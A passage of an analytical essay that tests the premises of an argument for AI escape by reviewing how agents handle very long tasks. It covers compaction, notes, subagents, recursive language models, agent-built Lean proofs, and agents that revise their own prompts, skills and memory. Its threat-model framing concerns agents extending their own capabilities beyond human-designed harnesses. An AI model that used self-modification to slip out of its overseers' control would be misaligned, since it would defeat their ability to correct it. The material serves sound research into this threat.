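In theory, an agent with a small window can do a long task if it stores material elsewhere and brings back the right pieces. The second premise of the argument for escape is that models can do this well on real tasks. Most agents in use in 2026 rely on rules that engineers wrote or habits that a model learned in training. Shah and Kathrotia count the coding agents Claude Code (Anthropic), Codex CLI (OpenAI) and Gemini CLI (Google) among the products of manual harness engineering, in which people read through failed runs and improve the prompts, tools and context compactors.

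### Compaction and pruning

Compaction usually starts when the history's token count gets close to the window's limit. The harness sends the history to a model with instructions to summarize it, typically covering the user's request, the decisions so far, the files the agent has changed and the work that remains. The harness then makes the next call with the summary in place of the old history, often followed by the last few messages word for word. Claude Code does this automatically as its window fills. Users can also start compaction themselves and say what the summary should keep.

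Suppose an agent has a million-token window, compacts at 800,000 tokens and writes summaries of 50,000 tokens. Each cycle after the first has room for 750,000 new tokens, so a run of ten million tokens needs 13 compactions. A detail from the first hour reaches the end only if every summary keeps it. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping it, the detail has about a 51% chance of surviving all 13.

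Pruning removes selected parts of the history and doesn't need a summary. It usually targets old tool output, which is bulky and soon out of date. A test log of 20,000 tokens matters while the agent is fixing the fault it revealed, but afterwards a one-line note that the test failed may be enough. If the agent needs the log again, it can often rerun the test. But it can't recover a deleted user message unless the harness has saved the conversation.

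Microsoft's *Agent Harness in Agent Framework* (2026) shows how a developer can combine such rules. The framework checks the history before each model call. In a sample shopping assistant, it shortens old tool results once there are more than seven messages, drops the oldest turns (a sliding window) once there are more than four turns, and truncates the history once there are more than 12 groups of messages. The thresholds are this low because the sample is a demonstration. The last question in the sample is which product the user asked about first, and a sliding window loses that kind of detail soonest.

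The model doesn't choose when any of these rules apply. If the model finds the right fix but the run fails because compaction dropped an earlier constraint, Shah and Kathrotia attribute the failure to the harness.

### Notes, files and retrieval

An agent can also save information to files before the harness removes it from the context. Claude Code loads CLAUDE.md at the start of each session, and Codex does the same with AGENTS.md. These files usually hold standing instructions, such as how to run a project's tests. On a task that lasts several days, the agent may keep a separate progress file listing finished steps and failed approaches, and read it at the start of the next session.

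Notes can be brief if the original material stays on disk. Any file the harness loads automatically has to be short, because it takes up part of every window. The agent must find everything else when it needs it, by searching for a word or using a retrieval system to find passages that resemble a query.

*MemGPT* (Packer et al., 2023) introduced an early and influential design for working past the context window. It imitates an operating system, which lets programs use more memory than a computer has by moving data between fast memory and disk. When the history fills a set share of the window, such as 70%, the harness warns the model so that it can save important facts. When the window is full, the harness moves older messages to a searchable store and adds their content to a running summary. The model can call functions that search this store or edit a short block of notes that always stays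 in the window.

In MemGPT, engineers set the thresholds and the model selects what to save and what to look up. As with any summary, information can be missing without the model detecting it, and the model then never searches for it.

### Subagents

An agent can give part of a task to a subagent, which has its own context window. Suppose an agent needs to find where a large program checks passwords, which might mean reading 40 files, or 400,000 tokens. If a subagent reads them and returns a paragraph naming two files, the main session grows by only a few hundred tokens. The summary still loses information, but the subagent knows the question before it starts reading, which avoids much of the difficulty of summarizing for later questions.

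An ordinary subagent doesn't see the rest of the history, so the main session has to put everything relevant into its request. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) finds that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with a well-defined request and result, but have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy.

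Recent products mostly keep a hierarchy of agents or add a shared record. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes an optional Claude Code feature in which a lead agent delegates research, debugging and building to teammates that work in parallel. Google's *Swarm (/swarm)* describes a similar feature in its Antigravity coding tool. Named agents split up the task and coordinate on a shared message board, and a verifier checks their work. *Archon*, an open system for writing computer-checked proofs, separates a planning agent from the agents that write the proofs, so that the details of each proof don't fill the planner's context.

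Coordination affects cost as well as quality. *Agent swarms and the new model economics* (Lin, 2026) compares older and newer versions of coding-tool company Cursor's agent swarm on building the database program SQLite from scratch. Better coordination gave similar quality at a fraction of the cost.

The methods differ in how much they leave to the model:

| Method | What engineers usually set | What the model usually chooses |
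|---|---|---|
| Compaction | The trigger and the summary instructions | Which details go into the summary |
| Pruning | Which material to remove, and when | Nothing |
| Notes and files | Which files load automatically | What to write, and which other files to open |
| Retrieval and paging | The store and the search functions | When to search, and for what |
| Subagents | Whether they are available, and their tools | When to delegate, and what to ask for |

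### Models trained to manage their own context

Engineers can also train a model to make more of these choices. In *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025) gave a model two extra tools. The first opens a branch for a subtask, and the second closes it with a short statement of the result. The harness then "folds" the branch by removing its intermediate steps from the context and keeping the result. Unlike an ordinary subagent, a branch starts with the main session's history, so the model doesn't have to explain the background again.

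Sun and colleagues trained the model with reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. They rewarded it for solving the task and penalized it for doing bulky work outside a branch or straying from the subtask inside one. Without such penalties, a model can succeed on tasks that fit comfortably in the window and never learn to fold.

On research questions that required many searches and on repairs to real software, the trained agent matched or beat an ordinary agent that kept its full history, while using an active context about a tenth the size. It also did significantly better than agents that summarized their context.

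This last result is relevant to whether the model or a fixed threshold should determine when to compact, but the two kinds of agent differed in more than timing. Folding removes one finished subtask and leaves the main thread intact, whereas an ordinary summary compresses everything at once. The advantage could come from this cleaner division of the work rather than from letting the model choose when to compact. A better test would give both agents the same summary format and vary only whether the model or a fixed threshold triggers compaction.

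Engineers designed both the folding tools and the training, so the gain doesn't count towards authorship.

### Two very long proofs

In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved it in a 129-page paper in 1995. The new proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Dozens of Claude agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, producing about six billion tokens of output. That is 6,000 times the million-token context window of current Claude models. With 50 agents, the average would be about 120 million tokens each.

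The first attempts failed. According to Anthropic, the agents had some early success but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped collaborating effectively. The effort succeeded after a switch to Prove2Me, a platform for writing computer-checked proofs. DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University, credits Tianyi Peng, Shuze Chen, Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha with building it. The success after the switch suggests that the way the agents stored and shared their progress had been a serious obstacle, although this was not a controlled experiment.

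*Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that divides the work into theorems. Each theorem has a card with a plain-language description and a formal Lean statement that nobody can alter after publication. An agent submits a proof as a separate file, and the platform accepts it only if Lean confirms that it proves exactly that statement, without gaps or new assumptions. An agent can also submit a disproof.

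If a theorem is too hard to prove in one go, an agent can write a "proof-sketch", which derives the theorem from smaller statements, some of which may still be unproved. Any agent can then try to prove those. The platform keeps a graph linking every theorem to the statements it depends on, and agents query this graph to find what they can work on next.

The graph lets an agent work without reading most of the project. The 13 million lines come to about 440 for each of the 29,511 theorems in the final proof. To use a theorem, an agent needs only its statement, which is usually far shorter. Mathematics in Lean suits a small context window unusually well because an agent can rely on a theorem without knowing its proof, whereas an ordinary summary may leave out something that a later step needs.

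Agents can still set out to prove the wrong statement. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, a timeline of the run, other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it, which caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent abandoned its planned argument after another pointed out an error. The agents also kept a shared plan, but parts of it were badly off. On the fifth morning, it still allowed one to three weeks for the rest of Mazur's theorem, an important step that the agents finished that evening.

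People did little of the mathematics during the run. The only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal, and they occasionally commented on priorities, as when Peng asked the agents to finish Mazur's theorem soon. But the agents worked from Darmon, Diamond and Taylor's simplified version of Wiles's proof, so they already knew roughly how the problem divides.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a larger project on the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of finite symmetries. About 100 mathematicians produced the original proof, roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. At 500 pages per 200,000 tokens, the articles alone would fill a million-token window six times, and mathematical notation probably takes more tokens per page. Engineers and mathematicians at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of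 agents for 24 days and produced a complete computer-checked proof of about 43.1 million lines.

Axiom's staff also gave the agents their initial plan, a blueprint with 108 milestones and 139 source works, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues show in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. Following it took more than translation, because the project exposed 34 notable departures from the published record that had to be resolved. The finished proof also takes a different route to avoid a problem in one published argument.

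Other projects have combined a shared record with compaction. *FormaTheoria* (2026) describes a system that a team based mainly at Tsinghua University applied to earlier parts of the same classification. It keeps approved results in a protected library and compacts the agents' context during long runs. A Chinese newspaper article, *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* (韩, 2026), reports that the longest single run lasted 9.17 days and went through hundreds of compactions, roughly one or more an hour. The system also records failed approaches so that agents don't repeat them. By August 2026, it had produced more than 994,000 lines of code, with chains of up to 458 results, each depending on the one before.

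A summary that dropped a result would do limited damage in such a system, because the result would still be in the library. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a single Lean file for a similar purpose. The file outlines the proof, maps its dependencies in ordinary language, and is the shared record for agents that build, audit, prove and repair it. This design addresses three reasons long projects fail even when no single step is too hard: statements drift, context decays, and a local repair breaks something far away.

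### Length, quality and authorship

All of these methods can pass the length test. The two finished proofs pass it because the agents' work and the resulting code are each far too long for one window.

Lean also maintains the quality of the proofs, because it checks the last theorem in a long project as strictly as the first. An agent that forgets earlier work can waste time but cannot introduce a false step into the result. Lean does not check that a formal statement means what people intended. For Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic used a separate program to confirm that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs.

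Few other tasks have such an exact check, a published route to follow and intermediate results that anyone can reuse without rereading the work behind them. A software project has some of these advantages, because tests catch many errors and one part of a program can use another through a short interface. A history of customer conversations has almost none of them, and compaction may lose exact details that someone asks about later. So the second premise holds for some very large tasks, but success on a proof is weak evidence that an agent would notice a connection between two conversations months apart.

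The people behind these systems generally don't claim that the agents designed them, but in a later experiment the agents came closer to doing so. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes how 1,000 agents reproduced the Fermat proof without Prove2Me or a researcher to direct them. Each agent had a command line, a file editor, Lean and its own branch of a shared code repository, and they all had access to an ordinary database. The prompt named one agent the lead and the other 999 its helpers, but gave no other instructions on how to organize themselves. The agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and record finished work.

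The team took 28.7 hours, used a third as many output tokens as the first project, and produced a proof a seventh as long. Even with the work divided among 1,000 agents, each agent produced an average of about two million output tokens, not counting the files and messages it read. That is about twice what fits in its context window.

Several things changed at once, so the improvement can't all be due to the agents' own organization. The agents ran on a newer model, and there were many more of them. They also started with 47 lemmas that the first project had proved and with 60 statements to prove, 59 of which were milestones toward the theorem. Engineers had chosen the database, set up the hierarchy and programmed the harness to send the lead 19 reminders of the time left.

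Still, the agents worked out for themselves how to use a general-purpose store on a task that earlier teams had failed at until people gave them a specialized store. To pass the authorship test, the agents would have to carry a working method like this into later tasks and do better than with the harness they were given.

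## Recursive language models, which process long input with code

The strongest evidence that models can use external state well comes from recursive language models (RLMs). Despite the name, an RLM is a harness around an ordinary model. In a paper published in December 2025 and revised in 2026, Zhang and colleagues used RLMs on inputs of up to 11 million tokens. On some of their tests, though, a simpler harness that puts the input in a file did about as well.

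### How the algorithm works

The harness starts an interactive Python session and stores the user's entire input there as a variable. It also adds a function that lets code in the session call a language model. The root model, which directs the work, receives only a short description of the input, such as its length and its first few characters. The harness then repeats a loop:

1. The root model writes some code.
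2. The harness runs the code in the session, where variables persist from one turn to the next.
3. The harness adds the code, and a shortened version of anything it printed, to the root model's history.
4. If the code has set a variable reserved for the final answer, the harness returns the contents of that variable. Otherwise, it calls the root model again.

The shortening in step 3 keeps long output from filling the root model's window. If the model prints a very long text, only the beginning enters its window, so it has to pass the text to other model calls in pieces. The history still grows a little each turn, which limits the number of turns.

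*Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) shows a complete run on a list of 787 general-knowledge questions. The task was to say whether questions about locations were more or less common than questions about people. The questions had no labels, so a program could not simply count each type.

The root model printed the first 500 characters to see the format, extracted the questions with code, and grouped them into batches of 20. After trying one batch, it ran code that did roughly this:

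```
for batch in batches:
    labels += ask_model("Label each question", batch)
```

The loop made 40 model calls. More code then counted 108 locations and 143 people, and the model set the answer to "less common", which was correct. The run took eight turns and 41 sub-calls (model calls made from code), and no call had to read the full list.

### Three flaws in a similar design

Zhang and colleagues compare their algorithm with a similar-looking one that they say has poor design choices. The second algorithm can also run code, search and call other models, but it puts the user's input directly into the model's history, so a long input overflows the context window and the harness has to compact it.

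It also requires the model to write out its final answer token by token. This is a serious restriction on OOLONG-Pairs, where the answer can be far longer than the input. In one run, Qwen3-Coder labelled 787 questions and found 131 users who met the task's condition. They form 8,515 pairs, which would take about 85,000 tokens to write at ten tokens a pair. Code built the list in two milliseconds and stored it in a variable.

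The remaining flaw is that code cannot call a model. The root model has to write out each sub-call request itself, so 40 batches need 40 separate requests. In an RLM, the two-line loop above would work equally well for 40,000 batches.

### Results with GPT-5

The main experiment used GPT-5, with the cheaper GPT-5-mini for the RLM's sub-calls. CodeQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about code repositories. At recursion depth 0, an RLM can run code but cannot make sub-calls. At depth 1, its code can call plain models, and at greater depths it can start further RLMs. The researchers also tested OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent, both with the input in the prompt and with it in a file. The table gives scores out of 100, with the average cost per task where the paper reports it.

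| Method | CodeQA (23,000–4.2 million tokens) | BrowseComp-Plus (6–11 million) | OOLONG (131,000) | OOLONG-Pairs (32,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 ($0.13) | 0.0 | 44.0 ($0.14) | 0.1 ($0.16) |
| Compaction agent | 58.0 ($1.31) | 70.5 ($0.57) | 46.0 ($0.13) | 0.1 ($0.13) |
| OpenCode, input in prompt | 18.0 | 0.0 | 32.0 | 3.1 |
| OpenCode, input in file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
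| RLM, depth 0 | 58.0 ($0.18) | 88.0 ($0.44) | 36.0 ($0.37) | 43.9 ($0.69) |
| RLM, depth 1 | 62.0 ($0.11) | 91.3 ($0.99) | 56.0 ($0.43) | 58.0 ($0.33) |
| RLM, depth 3 | 58.0 ($0.15) | 92.0 ($0.51) | 58.0 ($0.51) | 76.0 ($0.39) |

On BrowseComp-Plus, moving the input to a file raised OpenCode's score from 0.0 to 94.0. The depth-1 RLM scored 91.3, or four fewer correct answers out of 150, which is too small a difference to favor either. Context offloading is enough here because a search can discard nearly all the text. In one run, GPT-5 had to search 8.3 million tokens of documents for the winner of a beauty pageant at an unnamed town festival. It guessed which dishes and places the question might mean, searched for those words, and found the right article on its first attempt. It then used sub-calls to read the article and check the answer. The whole run cost about eight cents.

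Sub-calls are more useful when the model has to judge every item. On OOLONG, the RLM scored 36.0 without them and 56.0 with them. Without sub-calls, it had to label the questions using keyword rules. Its advantage over OpenCode, which scored 52.0, is less clear because the gap is only about two questions out of 50.

The gap on OOLONG-Pairs is much too large to dismiss in this way, even with only 20 queries. But the RLM already scored 43.9 at depth 0, so much of the gain came from using code and building the answer in a variable. OpenCode could also use code but scored 4.8, probably because writing out thousands of pairs is difficult. Sub-calls raised the RLM's score to 58.0, and deeper recursion raised it to 76.0.

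These results easily pass the length test. The evidence on quality is good but less complete. In Zhang and colleagues' context-rot tests, the RLM's scores declined more slowly than GPT-5's and were consistently higher beyond about 16,000 tokens. The RLM also answered all 20 BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly, even with 1,000 documents.

The benefit of recursion also depends on the model. Qwen3-Coder's OOLONG score fell from 48.0 at depth 1 to 26.0 at depth 2. The model often wrote code with syntax errors, and at greater depths the sub-calls could make the same mistakes. On CodeQA, it did best with no sub-calls.

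Smaller models struggled to operate the harness until the researchers trained them for it. They ran Qwen3-Coder as an RLM on 750 unrelated tasks, kept about 1,000 of the better runs, and trained the much smaller Qwen3-8B to imitate the root model's turns, producing RLM-Qwen3-8B. The training improved the smaller model's scores by a median of 28.3% across the four benchmarks and made its runs more than three times faster.

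### Training on short tasks and testing on long ones

If an RLM breaks a long task into short calls, training on short tasks might be enough to prepare it for long ones. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab tested this with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a fairly small open model. They trained it with reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times longer. For the RLM, they trained only the root model's turns, not the sub-calls.

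The table shows scores on the long versions, from 0 to 1, before and after training on a mixture of all six short tasks.

| Task | Training length (tokens) | Test length (tokens) | Model alone | Code without sub-calls | RLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRCRv2 (reproduce the right passage) | 32,000–64,000 | 2–4 million | 0.00 → 0.01 | 0.00 → 0.56 | 0.02 → 0.88 |
| GraphWalks (follow links in a graph) | Up to 128,000 | 256,000–1 million | 0.08 → 0.08 | 0.14 → 0.84 | 0.30 → 0.98 |
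| LongBench Pro (mixed questions) | 32,000 | 256,000 | 0.30 → 0.37 | 0.11 → 0.28 | 0.26 → 0.40 |
| OOLONG | 32,000 | 256,000 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.14 → 0.00 | 0.32 → 0.60 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 8,000 | 32,000 | 0.24 → 0.28 | 0.10 → 0.34 | 0.18 → 0.75 |
| Ada-LEval (pick the best answer) | 8,000 | 128,000 | 0.28 → 0.36 | 0.16 → 0.32 | 0.24 → 0.46 |

The RLM improved on every long task, while the model alone barely changed on most of them. The model alone is at a disadvantage on MRCRv2 because the inputs are far longer than its normal window of 262,144 tokens. Code without sub-calls also did well on MRCRv2 and GraphWalks, where the same short program works at any length. On OOLONG, which requires judgements about meaning, code without sub-calls ended at zero. The test sets are small, with 20 to 115 examples each, and the researchers picked the best checkpoint from each training run, so the scores may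 be somewhat inflated.

The paper's explanation is that the RLM keeps each call "locally in-distribution", meaning that every call gets an input of a kind the model can already handle, even when the task as a whole is unlike anything in training. The 787-question run came from training. Given 6,374 questions, the same model wrote essentially the same program and again used batches of 20. It made 321 sub-calls instead of 41, but none was harder than before. The root model didn't have a longer history to deal with either, since it finished in seven turns.

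An accompanying bound states what has to hold for this to work:

J ≥ R − ε₁ − Rε₂ − ε₃

Here J is the average reward on the new tasks and R is the highest possible reward. ε₁ is how far the trained system falls short of R on its training tasks. ε₂ measures how much the root model's choice of actions changes on the new tasks, and ε₃ measures how much less reward the same actions earn there. If R is 1 and the three errors are 0.10, 0.05 and 0.10, the average reward is at least 0.75. The bound does not specify when the errors will be small, so the researchers looked for evidence in the runs.

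For the root model, the researchers compared the text of each long run with the most similar training runs. Their main measure of similarity was the overlap in token counts between two runs divided by the combined total, so identical counts give 1. Long runs were generally more similar to training runs when a harness kept the input outside the context than when the model worked alone. For the sub-calls, the researchers checked OOLONG's labels against the known answers and found similarly high accuracy on short and long lists.

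One failure shows why both checks are necessary. In Pi, a coding harness whose model can also start subagents, the model prompted a subagent to count the lines with a certain label "using a shell command", although the file contained no labels. The subagent returned counts of 12 for one label and 1 for another. Pi's answer for the 787-question list was right, apparently by luck. On the 6,374-question list, the model made the same requests, received the same two counts, and gave the same answer, which was wrong for that list. The two runs had a similarity of 0.92, higher than the 0.60 for the successful pair of RLM runs.

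### Why seeing less can help

Yang and colleagues offer a theory of why the models they trained on full histories failed on longer problems. They assume that learning selects the shortest rule that fits the training data. If a rule that reads the whole history is shorter than any rule that reads only the current subproblem, the learner will choose it. They prove that the learner must then get at least one subproblem from its training data wrong when that subproblem appears without its original surroundings. A model that sees only the subproblem can't make this mistake, but it may still get new subproblems wrong.

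The tests used small six-layer models to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. Some models saw the full history, while others saw one subproblem at a time. Both groups evaluated the expressions almost perfectly within the training range. On runs 1.5 to 2 times the training limit, the full-history models scored 14.2% and the one-subproblem models scored 99.6%. Beyond five times the limit, the scores were 9.7% and 76.4%.

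The researchers also planted misleading clues. In one experiment, a number elsewhere in the history always matched the answer during training but not during testing. Models that could see the number copied it in 92.7% of test cases and got only 7.0% right, while models that couldn't see it got 87.3% right. This is clean evidence for the mechanism, but the setting is much simpler than an RLM's. The training data already divided each expression into the correct subproblems, which an RLM has to work out itself.

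### RLM-27B

Short-task training helped less on eight harder benchmarks, most of which need other ways of dividing the work. It raised the average score of a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, on these benchmarks from 46.1 to 48.5 in the RLM harness. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab then tried a more targeted method. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 sample tasks from each benchmark, separate from the test questions, and had it find a program that could solve them. Claude then made up new tasks with different content that the same program would solve. The researchers trained Qwen3.8-27B on about 8,000 example runs of these new tasks, some of which used prepared answers in place of real sub-calls.

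The resulting model, RLM-27B, averaged 58.5, which is 12.4 points (26.9%) higher than the untrained model. It also took 6.5 turns per task, down from 18.4, and used sub-calls in 97.4% of runs, up from 43.2%. The training tasks imitated the structure of each benchmark, so these results are stronger evidence that a model can learn a known way of dividing a task than that it can find a way to divide an unfamiliar one.

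RLM-27B also needed training to use recursion well. In another test, it had to solve four tasks in a row, each of which unlocked the next. It completed 55.2% of these sequences when it worked through them in one session. A hint to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh RLM after each step lowered this to 47.2%, but training on examples of that strategy raised it to 77.5%.

### Where the method fails

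The cost of a run is hard to predict. In the original experiments, the median RLM run was cheaper than the median GPT-5 call, but the average RLM run cost more because a few runs were very long. At depth 2 on OOLONG, the mean cost was $1.10 and the standard deviation was $3.25. Qwen3-Coder sometimes made hundreds or thousands of sub-calls on a simple task where GPT-5 made about ten, even with a warning in its prompt. In the OOLONG-Pairs run that found 131 users, Qwen3-Coder had a complete answer after the first step. It then rebuilt the answer several times and returned a different, incorrect one, at a cost of $1.12.

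A model can also divide the task badly. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on LongCoT-mini, a set of problems with many interdependent steps. Running the model as an RLM raised its overall score from 38.7 to 50.6 but lowered its mathematics score from 26.0 to 5.6. When the researchers added detailed instructions to split each problem into parts, send every part to a sub-call and check the results, the mathematics score rose to 32.0 and the overall score to 65.6.

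Errors in sub-calls matter more for some questions than others. A few wrong labels would not change the finding that 143 is more than 108. But if the labels for each user are right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, the labels for both users in a pair are right only about 90% of the time.

The hardest tasks require a model to judge combinations of items. Singhal, Bertsch and colleagues (2026), in *No More Free Lunch*, classify tasks by how the number of small judgements grows with the size of the collection. Finding every contradiction among 100 documents, for example, may take 4,950 judgements, one for each pair. OOLONG-Pairs is easier by this standard than its name suggests, because a model only has to label each question once and ordinary code can then form the pairs. To find contradictions, the model has to compare the documents pair by pair unless something else, such as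 the subject of each claim, rules out most pairs in advance.

Singhal and colleagues trained a small model separately on 22 tasks and gave it the full input in its window. As the input grew from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens, the model's average score fell from 0.910 to 0.788 on tasks where the number of judgements grows in line with the input, and from 0.851 to 0.511 on tasks where it grows faster. An RLM can spread the comparisons over many calls, but they still take compute. On five tasks from this collection, most of them of the harder kind, RLM-27B averaged 39.8, which is about twice the untrained model's 19.1 but still far from reliable.

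### Who designed the solution

The second premise therefore has good support for tasks that code can search or divide into independent judgements. It has much less support for tasks where many items interact, or where the model has to discover an unusual way to divide the work.

RLMs alone do not pass the authorship test. People designed the loop, the sub-call function and the instructions, and other harnesses, such as Prime Agent, have since adopted the design. The model writes its own program for each task, but the program disappears when the run ends. In RLM-27B the improvement lasts, but it is in the model's weights, and the model learned from programs that another model wrote.

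A change to the harness's plain-text instructions raised the LongCoT-mini score from 50.6 to 65.6 with the model's weights fixed. People wrote those instructions, but a self-modifying agent might be able to write similar ones by studying its own failed runs, and keep them for the next task.

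## Agents that revise their own notes, skills and memory design

Some agents study their past runs and save written lessons for later tasks. Others redesign the memory that holds those lessons. Both are relevant to the third premise, that agents can improve how they use external state by changing their own harness. A higher score after revision doesn't establish this, because the revised agent may have made more model calls or started from a better harness than the agent it is compared with. The clearest experiment would keep the model, starting harness and computing budget the same and only switch revision on or off, but few published comparisons do all of this.

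### A playbook of separate entries

In *Agentic Context Engineering* (ACE), Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) give an agent a "playbook" of lessons, which the harness puts in the model's context window for each task. They divide its upkeep among three roles. The Generator attempts a task. The Reflector reads the record of the attempt and draws lessons from what went well or badly. The Curator turns those lessons into short playbook entries. In the main experiments, one model played all three roles.

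Each entry contains a piece of advice, an identifier, and counters for how often the Generator has marked it helpful or harmful. The advice might be to keep requesting the next page of an address book because it returns only 20 contacts at a time. Ordinary code adds new entries and updates the counters, so the model never has to rewrite the whole playbook. The harness also removes near-duplicates, either after every change or only when the playbook outgrows the context window. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* (2026) introduces ReHarness, a later system that revises stored experience according to how well it works in subsequent tasks.

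ACE uses separate entries to prevent a failure that Zhang, Hu and colleagues call context collapse. They observed it in an earlier system, Dynamic Cheatsheet, in which a model rewrites all its notes after each task. They tested it on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps such as email. At step 60, the notes were 18,282 tokens long and accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model cut the notes to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the same agent scored with no notes.

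This is one case, so it doesn't show how often collapse happens, but even a small risk adds up when an agent rewrites all its notes after every task. A bad update to a single entry does much less damage than a bad rewrite of the whole set.

Even when its notes are stored as separate entries, an agent that keeps learning must eventually prune its playbook or retrieve only the relevant entries. The notes in that run had grown by about 300 tokens per step. At that rate, they would fill a million-token window after roughly 3,300 tasks and leave too little room for the agent's work well before then.

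### What the lessons added

DeepSeek-V3.1 in a standard harness averaged 42.4% across four measures of success on AppWorld. After ACE built a playbook from the training tasks, the average on separate test tasks was 59.4%. It was still 57.2% when the Reflector had no access to correct answers and relied on signals such as whether the agent's code ran.

Most of ACE's gain came from the simpler step of collecting lessons as separate entries, since ACE still scored 55.1% without the Reflector or repeated passes through the training tasks. Access to those tasks doesn't explain the gain, because putting worked examples from them straight into the prompt gave only 46.0%. A larger search doesn't explain it either, because ACE needed 357 runs of the agent, while GEPA, a method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt and tests the results, needed 1,434 to reach 46.4%.

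ACE's advantage over Dynamic Cheatsheet is less clear. When both systems learned during the test, ACE scored 59.5% and Dynamic Cheatsheet 51.9%, but ACE had already built a playbook from the training tasks. When it started without that playbook, it scored 56.1%.

ACE also needs reliable feedback. On a test of labelling items in financial documents, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 70.7% without ACE. ACE raised this to 76.7% when it was given the correct answer after each question, but lowered it to 67.3% when it wasn't. A coding agent gets an error message when its program fails, but a labelling agent has little to indicate that a label is wrong.

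ACE is good evidence for the third premise on ordinary tasks. People designed the learning procedure, but the same model that did the tasks worked out the lessons and wrote them down. ACE clearly outscored the standard harness. However, the benchmarks were not designed to exceed the model's context window, so they don't test whether a playbook helps with very long tasks.

### Skills that the agent can run again

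A model following a written lesson still has to work out each action. In a skill library, the agent saves procedures as programs and runs them again by name. This can also save space in the context window, since the model doesn't have to repeat the reasoning that produced the program.

In Continual Harness, the agent can edit its skills, system prompt, memories and descriptions of subagents. Karten's *Continual Harness* reports a July 2026 test on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games whose rules the player has to discover. The agent edits its harness as it plays. A separate model call, the Refiner, also rereads the record after a completed level, after a lost game and at regular intervals, then revises all four components without restarting the game. Each memory has a confidence rating from 1, an untested guess, to 5, a repeatedly confirmed rule, which helps keep early guesses from being accepted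 as facts.

With Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Continual Harness scored 20.54% on the 25 public games and cost $774 in total. Hermes, another harness that can save skills, scored 8.25% with the same model and cost $5,674. In Continual Harness, 62% of the actions came from saved skills. Hermes saved a skill or memory in only about 13 of its 18,717 tool calls. It mostly wrote one-off code, repeatedly rewriting the same kinds of solver and map reader.

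More spending can't explain the higher score, but the two harnesses' different tools and stopping rules might. Continual Harness stopped playing a game if a level took more than five times as many actions as a human needed, while Hermes could continue up to 10,000 actions. These rules exaggerate the reported gap in actions used on completed levels, which was 1.48 times the human number for Continual Harness and 15.30 times for Hermes. Hermes completed more levels, 70 to 64, but the benchmark rewards efficiency.

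A run of Continual Harness with the Refiner and skill-saving switched off would have been more informative. Earlier tests on two Pokémon games came closer to testing whether it matters who writes the harness. The agent started without hand-made tools or game-specific instructions and reached early and middle milestones about as efficiently as it did in a harness people had built for the games.

### Prime Agent

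In August 2026, Prime Intellect released Prime Agent, an open-source harness that combines Continual Harness with a recursive language model. The model can still search its full history after compaction. *Prime Agent* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides what the agent can save into prompt notes (rules of behaviour), memories (facts), skills (executable procedures) and subagent specifications (reusable roles). Entries normally belong to one session, but the agent can make them global so later sessions can use them.

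The agent can edit entries directly, or a background model call can review the history and suggest edits. The harness applies an edit only between turns, and records what prompted it and its intended effect. Previous versions remain available, so a bad edit can be rolled back. Ren and colleagues describe being easy to reverse as a general advantage of changing the harness instead of the model's weights. Refinement can't change Prime Agent's base prompt, much as EURISKO's heuristics couldn't change the small protective layer that Lenat added.

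The headline result in *Prime Agent*, a launch post by Karten, Zhang and Thomas, is a score of 95.5% on ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Opus 5, compared with 30%. The 30% is an outside reference value, not the result of a matched experiment. When the researchers ran the games in Claude Code and Codex, they got lower scores than Anthropic and OpenAI had published, so they used the published results for comparison. They acknowledge that this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness. It also doesn't separate the effect of refinement from that of code, subagents or longer runs.

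Their comparisons on long tasks used the same model in two harnesses. The table shows some of the results. Scores range from 0 to 1, and Prime Agent's score comes first in each pair.

| Test | GLM-5.2: Prime Agent / Pi | Opus 5: Prime Agent / Claude Code | GPT-5.6 Sol: Prime Agent / Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOLONG (128,000 tokens) | 0.700 / 0.420 | 0.900 / 0.920 | 0.940 / 0.900 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.874 / 0.556 | 0.929 / 0.922 | 0.911 / 0.895 |
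| LongBench v2 (expert questions) | 0.680 / 0.696 | 0.744 / 0.746 | 0.714 / 0.704 |
| LongCoT-Mini (long reasoning) | 0.638 / 0.613 | 0.722 / 0.558 | 0.671 / 0.681 |
| EmulatorBench (writing console emulators) | 0.208 / 0.000 | 0.047 / 0.062 | 0.275 / 0.228 |

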